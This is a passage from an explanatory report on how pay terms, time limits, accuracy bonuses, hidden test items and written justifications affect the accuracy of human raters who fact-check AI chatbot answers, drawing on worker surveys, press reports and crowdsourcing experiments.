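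In the blog post *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing paid AI training work. The employer required monitoring software on the worker's own laptop, based performance scores on how long each task took, and reassigned tasks that ran over the time limit. Salomons, who had previously worked in a government job where staff would delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug, called time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". The tasks were matching images, reviewing model output and writing prompts, so only some resembled fact-checking.

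### A survey of 160 data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week.

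Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group, or at least a third of the whole sample, felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The share among all data workers could be quite different, because people with complaints are more likely to answer a union's survey. The sample also includes content moderators and writers as well as people who check facts. The survey is better evidence that tight time targets exist at several companies than of how common they are.

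One interviewee, a Digitive worker on a Google project, had a job very close to checking model factuality. The worker had five minutes per task and said, "I do fact-checking all day with a strict handling time". Another interviewee had to read an essay, grade it and write feedback in five minutes.

The survey also asked about quality measures, which could in principle offset the time pressure. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing, while 50% found the measures somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. When one Outlier worker with a business background appealed against a reviewer without one, managers usually advised submitting more good work to bring up the average. That advice gives raters a reason to work faster after a rejection.

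Suspension is a real threat behind these measures. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 31% of respondents had been suspended, although they also describe the share as "nearly a quarter". Of those workers, 88% received no pay while suspended. One was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, before a manager stepped in. The threat should make raters careful if they know what triggers a suspension, but if they can see only a timer, their safest course is to finish before it runs out.

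Even a clear accuracy target may do little to make raters find errors. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy. If 3% of the items contain errors, a rater who passes every item meets that target without reading any of them. If 10% contain errors, a rater who raises no false alarms can miss three in ten and still meet it. Raters would have to catch a much larger share of errors to meet the target if the company tested them mainly on items that contain errors.

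Unpaid time adds to the pressure. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they earned anything for that time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. When tasks come from a shared pool and waiting is unpaid, a rater who spends longer on one item may also miss the next.

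### Time limits for people rating Google's answers

Press reports on Google's raters go back to the early months of its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, drew on six contract workers and on internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The subjects included medication doses and state laws, in which the raters had no special expertise. Wen and colleagues also gave their raters three minutes, but those raters had a much longer text to search and didn't have to find it themselves.

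Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the supplier Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed required of raters could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In an interview with *The Register*, he said that verifying an answer could take up to 15 minutes and that raters got two minutes, according to the article *Google Bard AI fact checker gives damning statement*.

The deadlines were only part of the problem, because the instructions Alba quotes asked for little checking. Raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and "a rigorous fact check" was unnecessary when they assessed how helpful an answer was. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines treated the mistake as minor. A rater who followed them would give a good score to an answer with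 a known error, even with more time. Such scores may measure helpfulness well, but they are unsuitable as gold labels for factuality.

Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It also said that ratings don't directly affect what its models produce and that it has many other ways of improving accuracy. Stackhouse also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It added that suppliers, as the employers, set pay, hours and tasks. Appen didn't respond, and Accenture, another supplier, declined to discuss its clients.

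Two years later, the limits were still short for at least some raters. *The Guardian* reported in September 2025 on the thousands of people who rate Gemini's answers and Google's AI search summaries through GlobalLogic. In a passage reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater who had worked on these products since March 2024 described having to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and having panic attacks under the pressure. Ten minutes is longer than three, but the comparison means little unless we know how long the answers were and how many claims they contained.

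### Skipping the task, working unpaid or asking a model

Raters who can't check an item properly in the time allowed can skip or escalate it instead of submitting a careless verdict. More than 60% of the workers in the union's survey said they did this at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% said they did it every week. Skipping is honest and keeps some bad labels out of the data, but if skipped items go back into the pool, the longest and hardest ones may end up with the raters most willing to rush. Other raters exceed the time limit and do the extra work unpaid, so the company gets more careful labels than it pays for.

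Raters can also save time by asking a language model. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said in an August 2025 interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters were told to ask Gemini about things they didn't know instead of doing their own research. Lauzon understood the aim to be collecting as many data points as possible: "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes". If raters use Gemini to check Gemini's answers, they will miss false claims that the model makes consistently. Their labels would also make an automatic judge built on the same model look more accurate than it is, because the judge and the supposedly human labels would share the same mistakes.

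Some raters use AI models against the rules. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. Accuracy is one of several qualities they look for. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. The documents forbid reviewers to use even Grammarly or translation software. One contractor who admitted using AI said they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

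Cox doesn't report that these contractors had tight time limits or earned more for working faster, so time pressure may not explain their use of AI. Boredom would explain the one first-hand account just as well. Pay per item would strengthen the temptation to use AI, since a rater who gets a verdict from a model in one minute can finish several times as many items. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects watch for AI use and treat very fast work as one possible sign of it, which gives raters some reason not to go too fast.

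Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the same article, excerpted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

### Missing accuracy figures

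Workers can describe their pay rules, timers and instructions from experience, and accounts from different companies agree on the main points. They know much less about how many errors they miss, because they usually never find out. Workers who say five minutes is too short may be right, but the survey measured that opinion, not label accuracy.

No AI company or supplier appears to have published how accurate its labels are under different pay terms or time targets. The closest research is a study by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers paid by throughput missed most errors. But all the workers in that study were paid this way, so they might have done as badly for an hourly wage.

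Suppliers could probably use their own records to find out whether shorter time targets affect raters' accuracy. One Telus worker said the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, and the timers already log how long each task takes. When a project shortens its time target, a supplier could compare raters' detection and false alarm rates on these tasks before and after the change. It would have to compare the same raters, because slow and careful ones may be the first to leave when the target drops. Raters would also have to be unable to recognise the quality-control tasks, or they would take more care on those than on the rest of their work.

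## Paying for correct verdicts

An accuracy bonus gives raters a reason to take their time when throughput pay encourages them to rush. Such bonuses are common in research. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of payment schemes in experiments where people make decisions with an AI system's help, reports that most bonuses depended on performance, usually measured by accuracy. But researchers who offer everyone the same bonus, as Wen and colleagues did, can't tell whether it made anyone more careful, because they have no comparison group that can't earn it.

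### Twenty planted typos

The most thorough set of comparisons comes from proofreading. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk $0.50 to find the spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had inserted 20 typos into each article without telling workers how many there were. The task closely resembles finding planted factual errors in a long answer, except that workers don't have to search for evidence.

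In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,000 workers to different payment terms. Some heard nothing about a bonus, others got an extra $1 however many typos they found, and others got the $1 only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. On average, workers in each of the two $1 groups found 1.3 more typos than those with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less, with an average total payment of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the flat payment, because only about half of the workers earned it.

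A flat $1 bonus made people work harder even though it was guaranteed. Ho and colleagues suspected this was because workers didn't regard their basic pay as guaranteed. A customer on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work, and the worker then loses the payment and some reputation. To test this, they promised half of the workers that finding a single typo would be enough to get paid. The promise reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the flat $1. It made no significant difference to those who could earn the conditional bonus.

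So higher wages might also make commercial raters more careful, but only if they believe they could lose their work for careless verdicts. Few workers in the union's survey were sure what could lead to that.

A second set of experiments varied the terms of the bonus. Once again, a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos that others found raised the average, this time by 1.2. A 25% threshold raised it by 1.1, although the evidence for this is a little weaker (p = 0.08). When workers had to find 100%, their results didn't differ clearly from those of workers with no bonus or with the 75% threshold. Some may have decided that they couldn't earn the bonus.

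Workers who had to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer typos than workers with the 25% target, and fewer even than workers with no bonus. The two targets were almost the same, since the article had 20 typos, and the workers with the "at least 5" target didn't stop reading any earlier. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers who saw a percentage may have imagined a higher target. If so, raters may do better when they can't tell exactly how much is enough.

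A bonus of $0.05 had no effect. Across the amounts tested, up to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that workers found and don't report how many correct words the workers flagged. The bonus rule didn't penalise false alarms either, so some of the improvement could have come from workers flagging words more readily. A separate experiment makes that explanation less likely. Workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures, half of them identical, and said whether each pair matched. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including one that got a flat $1.50. Workers who merely reported differences more readily would also have got more of the identical pairs wrong.

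### When trying harder doesn't help

The same bonus didn't improve accuracy on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers typed out two handwritten passages, and some could earn $1 for getting 90% of the words right in one of them. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% right, so there was little room to improve. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, but bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no detectable difference, since replaying a recording does little for someone who can't make out the accent.

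Ho and colleagues think the pattern depends on whether a task is effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work. Among workers with no bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading, as mentioned earlier, and 0.17 more correct answers on the pictures. For handwriting and speech, time didn't predict quality. The researchers therefore recommend a pilot test in which the customer pays a few workers a fixed amount, plots each worker's time against the quality of the work, and considers a bonus only if the slower workers did better.

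The test costs little to run, but as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only a correlation. Careful workers may be slower and more accurate, as may also be true in the studies of time. In a pilot on fact-checking, every rater should check the same answers, so that harder items don't distort the comparison, and the company should plot detection and false alarm rates separately. It could also require some raters, chosen at random, to spend longer.

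More effort probably makes raters more accurate on claims such as the year of a Nobel Prize, but much less so on medical claims that they lack the knowledge to judge. A pilot that mixes both kinds of claim would show only a weak relationship between time and quality, even if a bonus would help a lot with the dates.

### How large a bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues put the worker's decision into a formula:

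U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

In this formula, q is the quality of the work, p the basic pay and b the bonus. Pr(base | q) and Pr(bonus | q) are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment at that quality, and c(q) is the time and effort the work takes. The worker chooses the quality that maximizes U, the overall benefit. If basic pay is certain, the first term is the same at every quality and gives the worker no reason to take care. If basic pay is uncertain, a higher p makes care more worthwhile, which would explain why the flat $1 worked.

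The incentive a bonus gives for extra care depends on how much that care raises the rater's chance of getting it. Suppose that three more minutes on an item raise a rater's chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 80%, and that the rater values time at $15 an hour. The three minutes cost the rater $0.75, but raise the chance of the bonus by only ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $7.50 to cover the time. If the company checks only one verdict in ten, the bonus has to be at least $75. Wen and colleagues added a bonus of $1.50 for a correct answer to a reading question. Even with every verdict checked, that amount would cover about 36 seconds of work for the same improvement.

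These figures are so high because most of the money pays for verdicts the rater would have got right anyway. At $7.50 per correct verdict and 80% accuracy, the company pays an average of $6 per item to get $0.75 worth of extra work.

A single bonus for a whole batch is much more efficient. Suppose the company checks 20 verdicts and pays only if at least 16 are correct. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 63% chance. Taking three more minutes on each of the 20 items costs the rater $15, so a bonus of about $38 is enough to offset this. The careful rater receives an average of $24 per batch, or $1.20 per item.

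Workers earned the proofreading bonus by passing a threshold. At 0.42 typos a minute, finding 1.3 more typos takes about three minutes, worth $0.30 at the $6 an hour that Ho and colleagues aimed to pay. A $1 bonus justifies the extra time if finding those typos raises the chance of passing by at least 30 percentage points, which is plausible for a worker near the threshold. The $0.05 bonus was worth at most 30 seconds of work.

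Raters paid by throughput earn less when they slow down, so the first part of any accuracy bonus only makes up for that loss. A much smaller bonus might be enough for raters on a plain hourly wage.

### A three-cent bonus and a list of blocked workers

Bonus size may also explain the weak results of a well-known earlier study. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen ways of motivating online workers, four of which tied pay to answer quality. According to Ho and colleagues, only one of those four had a significant effect, and it penalised workers whose answers disagreed with other people's. The bonus was just $0.03 on top of $0.30, and at $6 an hour, $0.03 would pay for 18 seconds of work.

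Very small bonuses may worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions with a tiny bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, perhaps because the payment made them less interested in doing well for its own sake. Another study found no difference between bonuses of $0.04 and $0.32 on base pay of $0.01, but even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and every group received a bonus.

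Results were more encouraging in a task close to checking model factuality. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), Mechanical Turk workers compared machine-written summaries with the original news articles, sentence by sentence. To monitor the workers, the researchers added deliberately wrong sentences, such as ones with a reversed meaning or taken from a different article. They blocked anyone who got fewer than half of these right or failed a simple check that they had read the article. Workers earned bonuses for scoring at least 60% on the added sentences and for completing sets of ten annotations. The researchers blocked fewer than 10% of workers with the bonuses, compared with 30% without them.

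This fits Ho's explanation, since workers had the article in front of them and could catch most of these errors by reading carefully. But Pagnoni and colleagues don't report assigning the bonuses at random, so the two sets of workers may have differed in other ways. The figures also measure how many workers fell below a low standard, not how many real errors the remaining workers found. The bonus for completing sets of ten could have caused the drop in the number below that standard.

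### Tests of bonuses on facts

The closest thing to a randomised test on model output is a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Online workers used web searches to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Majority verdicts from three trained fact-checkers served as gold labels. The researchers divided the workers into groups, and workers in one group could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy.

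On the 280 sentences that an automatic judge was least sure about, workers with the bonus were right 68.9% of the time and workers without it 67.3%. That difference could easily be chance, although the bonus did slow workers down.

The bonus looks large enough to matter. Workers rated about 14 sentences an hour. Over 14 sentences, a worker who is right 67% of the time has an 11% chance of reaching the threshold, and one who improves to 77% has a 34% chance. That improvement was worth nearly a quarter of the hourly rate. Workers also didn't lose pay by slowing down.

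The workers may already have been trying. Jain and colleagues paid everyone by the hour, explained why the work mattered and asked them to favour quality over quantity. Two other changes coincided with larger gains on the same sentences. Showing workers the search results and quotations that the automatic judge had collected raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. In a later round, when many workers had more practice, they reached 74.1% with no bonus and no help. Skill and access to evidence seem to have limited these workers more than effort did.

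The bonus may still have helped with harder sentences. Where the automatic judge was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.049). But this was one comparison among several, and the overall figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences fell from 71.3% to about 70%. With roughly 70 people per group, the experiment was also too small to rule out an overall gain of several points. The bonus didn't stop people from following the automatic judge's reasoning when it was wrong.

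In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025), 662 Americans judged 18 news items that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. All participants received $3, and half could also earn $0.20 for each correct verdict. The bonus changed accuracy only from 53.6% to 54.2%. Some participants could also press a button to reveal the right answer on up to nine items. Their accuracy was 72.1% without the bonus and 72.5% with it, and the bonus didn't make them press the button more often. In a follow-up, a bonus of $1 per correct verdict was no more effective.

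The button accounts for almost all of the 18.5-point improvement. Participants who had the button but no bonus pressed it on 40% of items. If they got all of those right and did no better than the control group on the rest, they would have scored 72%, which matches their actual score. They were already using about seven of their nine chances to press it, so even an effective bonus could not have increased checking much. Participants without the button could do little in response to a bonus except think harder about each headline.

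Bonuses did help in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022), which gave people more scope to check. Each participant rated the scientific validity of a single Facebook post, and could take as long as they liked and search the web freely. In the first experiment, which had 2,384 participants in its analysis, some could double their £0.70 fee by giving the right verdict. Across this and a second experiment, the bonus raised accuracy and made people more likely to use fact-checkers' techniques, such as looking up what other websites said about a source.

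Free access to the web probably explains much of the contrast, since it gives extra effort more chance to improve accuracy. The bonus's monetary value alone does not explain why it worked. Participants earned about £8.40 an hour, so a ten-point improvement in their chance of winning £0.70 was worth only 30 seconds of their time. Panizza and colleagues suggest that the money also made accuracy feel more relevant. If so, a modest bonus may have more effect than its monetary value implies, at least for someone judging a single post, though a rater who checks posts all day might soon stop noticing it.

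Two experiments on politically charged claims also gave different results. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, 462 Americans judged 16 headlines to the best of their knowledge, and a bonus of up to $1 for correct answers made them more accurate and less partisan. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, 350 Mechanical Turk workers judged 20 little-known research findings, half of them altered to state the opposite, and a bonus of $0.10 per correct verdict did little to reduce partisan belief. Perhaps a bonus helps only when people already have relevant knowledge that they would otherwise not use.

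None of these results gives separate detection and false alarm rates for people checking model answers with and without a bonus. The most relevant evidence, from Jain and colleagues, suggests at most a small gain when raters already earn an hourly wage and have no reason to rush. No one has tested whether a bonus would help raters paid by throughput, who have more room to improve.

### Hidden items with known answers

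To pay for correct verdicts, a company has to know which verdicts are correct, but it wouldn't need raters if it knew that for every item. The usual solution is to hide some items with known answers among the rest and base the bonus on those.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose such items for people who compare pairs of model answers. They conclude that the items must have certain answers and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 people, they compared hidden items that met these criteria with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Success on the hidden items better predicted who did the rest of the work accurately. The experiment did not test whether a bonus would make anyone more careful.

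Liu and colleagues suggest picking the items on which an automatic scoring model is most confident. If a company did this with factual claims, it would pay raters for finding errors that an automatic judge already finds easily, but not for finding subtle ones. Having specialists research some difficult claims thoroughly would work better, though it would cost more.

The company also needs many hidden items, because luck plays a large part in short tests. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, a rater with 80% accuracy fails 37% of the time. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, that rater fails only about 9% of the time, and a rater with 70% accuracy passes about 16% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens of items and a hundred. Raters can also recognise a small set of items more easily and share the answers.

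Their mathematical analysis also shows that as a test becomes more precise, raters can safely reduce their effort until they only just pass. The role of luck in who gets the bonus therefore shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n hidden items. By that rule, going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4.

Raters' incentives also depend on how many of the hidden claims are false. If only one in ten is false, a rater who checks perfectly scores ten percentage points higher than one who passes every claim. Even for raters who would catch every error, the bonus would again have to be $7.50 per correct verdict to make three minutes of checking worthwhile.

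Making half of the hidden claims false strengthens the incentive to find errors, but it also rewards raters for flagging claims more readily. Take rater A from the earlier example of 1,000 claims, who catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of true claims. On this test, the rater can score best by flagging more claims, without checking any better, until they catch 83% of errors and flag 17% of true claims. On the original 1,000 claims, that means 17 missed errors and about 154 false alarms, instead of 40 and 45. To prevent this, the company can make correct verdicts on true claims count for more in the bonus. The altered sentences that Pagnoni and colleagues used were all wrong, so their bonus did nothing to discourage false alarms.

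### Paying raters to agree

Paying raters when their verdicts match those of other raters is cheaper, because nobody needs to know the right answer, but it can also reward them for a shared mistake. Suppose raters catch 40% of a certain kind of error, and the company pays each rater for matching another chosen at random. A rater who has found such an error will match 40% of the time by flagging it and 60% of the time by passing it, so flagging it lowers the rater's expected pay. The loss grows as other raters miss more of these errors.

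Economists and computer scientists have designed more sophisticated versions, known as peer prediction. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), uninformative answers could earn more than honest ones under the early versions. A later design subtracts the agreement expected from each rater's overall habits. Two raters who pass every claim earn nothing, because their constant agreement is fully expected from their habits.

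Even this design fails if raters can base their verdicts on something easier to judge than the truth. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays by glancing at length and grammar. Raters could similarly flag whatever sounds hesitant and pass whatever sounds confident. Their verdicts would vary from claim to claim and still match, so they'd be paid for agreeing more often than their habits predict. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on raters' reports can guarantee that honest, careful work pays best, unless its designer knows in advance how raters' judgements are distributed.

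People learn to exploit such rules. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers played a simple peer-prediction game that showed them their possible earnings. They soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more, while people with no incentive to be truthful often told the truth anyway. Real raters usually work alone and can't see the payoffs as clearly, so they may take longer to find such a strategy. They could still drift towards it unintentionally, because tone affects many of them in the same way.

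Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme, in which the company has a trusted evaluator check a random share of verdicts, pays for those according to how well they match the evaluator's, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that, for the peer-prediction rules they examined, this needs fewer trusted checks than combining the checks with payments for agreement between raters. The scheme is similar to using hidden items, but the trusted evaluator judges ordinary work afterwards, so raters have no special items to recognise.

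Ho and colleagues also used other workers' answers to set their proofreading threshold, apparently without trouble. But they rewarded workers for finding what others had found and didn't penalise them for finding more. And typos are easy to agree on once someone has noticed them.

A contest removes the need to choose a pass mark, but it still needs a way to rank the verdicts, and it gives little incentive to anyone who doesn't expect to win. In the 2,784-person experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help, perhaps because it was too small or because most people thought they couldn't win it.

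### Bonuses for stated confidence

Some researchers ask raters for a probability as well as a verdict. A company producing gold labels could use these probabilities to send the claims that raters feel unsure about to adjudication. But if the bonus depends on stated confidence, it has to reward raters for reporting their uncertainty honestly.

Suppose a company pays a rater $1 times the probability the rater gave to the correct verdict, and the rater is 70% sure that a claim is false. Stating 70% earns $0.70 if the claim is false and $0.30 if it is true, an average of $0.58. Stating 100% earns $1 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true, an average of $0.70, so the rater earns the most on average by pretending to be certain.

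A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which people earn the most, on average, by stating what they really believe. One such rule pays $1 minus the square of the error. Suppose a rater believes there is a 70% chance that a claim is false. Stating 70% gives an error of 0.3 if the claim is false and 0.7 if it is true, so the payment is $0.91 or $0.51, an average of $0.79. Stating 100% would average $0.70, and stating 50% would earn $0.75 either way.

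Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use a proper scoring rule for their programming bonus, because they wanted to discourage raters from answering "50%". Under their payments, raters earned the most on average by claiming full confidence in whichever verdict they thought more likely. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a payment rule from earlier work on eliciting beliefs, which paid up to $3 depending on stated confidence. In its main sample, people were right 66% of the time and stated an average confidence of 70%. The study had no group under a different rule, so the payment may not explain why these figures were fairly close.

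A rule that rewards raters for reporting their confidence honestly also weakens their incentive to check. If extra care raises a rater's belief in the right verdict from 70% to 80%, and the maximum bonus is $1, the average payment under the squared-error rule rises by five cents, from $0.79 to $0.84. Under a plain bonus for correct verdicts, it rises by ten cents. The squared-error rule would therefore need a maximum bonus of $15 instead of $7.50 to justify the same three minutes of checking.

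## Requiring raters to justify their verdicts in writing

A company can pay an accuracy bonus only on items whose answers it already knows or has someone check. A written justification provides some evidence of the rater's work on every item, including those nobody else has checked. Its usefulness depends on what raters have to submit.

### What a rater might submit

Suppose a rater flags the earlier biography's false claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1910. The table shows what the rater could submit along with the verdict.

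| Form of justification | What the rater submits | What a reviewer can easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | "She won it a year later" | Whether the reason fits the verdict |
| Copied passage | A sentence from a reference work that gives 1911 | Whether the passage supports the verdict |
| Source link | The address of the page | Whether the page exists and covers the topic |
| Marked error with a comment | "1910" highlighted, with the note "wrong year" | Which words the rater objects to |
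| Corrected value | "1911" | Whether other raters gave the same value |

Requiring a written justification could reduce missed errors by forcing the rater to look the claim up. A rater who has to paste in a sentence from a source must at least open a page that mentions the subject. Justifications also expose careless work, because a rater who submits the same sentence for 20 different claims is easy to spot. When two raters disagree, a reviewer can read the evidence each one submitted instead of repeating the whole search.

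The danger is that many task designs ask for a justification only when the rater marks something as wrong. "Correct" is then the cheap answer. Suppose a rater earns $1 for a correct verdict, and explaining a flag takes two minutes, which the rater values at $0.50. If the rater thinks a claim is 60% likely to be false, flagging it brings in $0.60 on average but costs $0.50, while passing it brings in $0.40 and costs nothing. The rater does better by passing a claim that is probably false. In general, flagging pays only if the probability that the claim is false is higher than

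1/2 + c / (2b)

where c is the cost of explaining a flag and b is the bonus. In this example the threshold is 75%. If "correct" needed an equally costly explanation, it would go back to 50%.

### A copied passage with every verdict

The most encouraging evidence comes from judging search results. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, which extends a 2016 conference paper by McDonnell and others, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) collected about 10,000 judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. They used 700 pages and paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.05 per judgment. In the standard version, workers only chose a rating, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another version, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support whichever rating they chose. The researchers then reduced the ratings to relevant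 or not relevant and compared them with existing expert judgments.

| Measure | Rating only | Rating and copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority of five workers | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 s | 29 s |

Fleiss' kappa is like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Requiring raters to supply a passage seems to have been enough to improve agreement. The researchers ignored the passages when they calculated these figures, so the improvement doesn't come from discarding answers with bad passages.

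Every measure favours the version with passages, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the published figures aren't quite consistent. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and their majority is right 84% of the time, kappa can't be higher than about 0.43, yet the reported value is 0.61. The figures for the version with passages have the same problem.

Some of the difference may also come from who did the work. Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have avoided or abandoned the version with passages because it paid the same and looked slower. If the people who left were mainly those who wanted to click through quickly, the remaining workers would have been more careful from the start. Experience didn't explain the result in the part of the data the researchers still had, since accuracy was higher with passages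 among both experienced workers (78.5% compared with 63%) and inexperienced ones (74.7% compared with 61.5%). But that check doesn't rule out a difference in how careful the workers were. A company that imposed the requirement on its existing raters couldn't count on the careless ones leaving.

The results also don't separate pages wrongly accepted from pages wrongly rejected. Every rating needed a passage, so there is no obvious reason for a large criterion shift, but the published accuracy figures can't rule one out.

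### How much longer a justification takes

The finding that copying a passage took almost no extra time applies only to experienced workers, those who judged at least 20 pages. They made up 8% of the workers and supplied about half of the judgments. Their times fell with practice on both versions, but more slowly when they had to copy a passage. In a project that relies on many people doing a few items each, justifications would therefore add more time per item than the two-second difference suggests.

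Other studies found much larger differences. Kutlu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which marking the words that supported a verdict doubled the time needed to classify film reviews. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed Mechanical Turk workers on 200 short film reviews. Workers averaged 141 seconds to label a review as positive or negative, and 263 seconds to label it and highlight the words that supported the label. Two minutes is surprisingly long for labelling a short review, so the timings may include pauses, but pauses alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

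The difference between the studies may depend on how much evidence workers had to supply. Someone who has just read a page can quickly copy the first suitable passage, but highlighting every word that matters means going through the text again. The web-page workers also had a reason to take the first suitable passage, because they earned the same $0.05 however well they chose.

Fact-checking raises a different problem because the evidence isn't in front of the rater. Requiring a link adds only a few seconds for a rater who would have searched anyway, but it makes one who would have skipped the search do it. Suppose reading a claim and giving a verdict takes 30 seconds and a search takes another 90. If raters search on a third of the claims, as people did in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, they average 60 seconds per claim. If every verdict needs a link, they average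 120. The extra minute goes entirely to searches that raters would otherwise have skipped, where it should help most.

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, required 200 American workers to link to the web page they had used for each verdict. The workers judged statements by politicians and other public figures in the United States and Australia. They found pages through a built-in search engine that left out the professional fact-checkers' own sites, and the system accepted only links that had appeared in the search results. Workers took an average of 85 seconds to search and give their overall verdict, and they got faster over the first few statements.

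Even though they had to supply a link, these workers tended to agree with the statements, including false ones, although the researchers had chosen a balanced set of true and false statements. The researchers suggest that their rating scale, which ran from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", may partly explain this. Individual workers hardly agreed with one another, but the average of ten workers' ratings rose with the experts' ratings. Since every worker had to supply a link, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without one.

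A link is also weak evidence that a worker checked the claim. The system confirmed that the link came from the search results but not that the page supported the verdict, so a worker could paste in the first result without reading it. Workers in the later experiment by Roitero and colleagues rarely looked past the first link. A copied passage would be harder to supply without reading the page, and a reviewer could check it faster.

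Long tasks like this one also drive people away. Of the 681 people who started it, 200 finished, 355 gave up, and 126 failed the quality checks too many times. The link requirement can't explain all of these losses, because 184 people left after an opening questionnaire, before judging anything.

### When only "incorrect" needs a correction

Beck and colleagues tested a one-sided requirement directly. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a claim about one of its figures, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Companies report emissions in three categories called scopes, one of which includes emissions from purchased electricity. Participants marked each claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models make.

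Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right value whenever they marked a claim as incorrect, while the others only had to click. Marking a claim as correct took one click for everyone. The researchers used the first three tables for a separate test, so the results come from the other seven, of which four had a wrong claim and three had a correct one.

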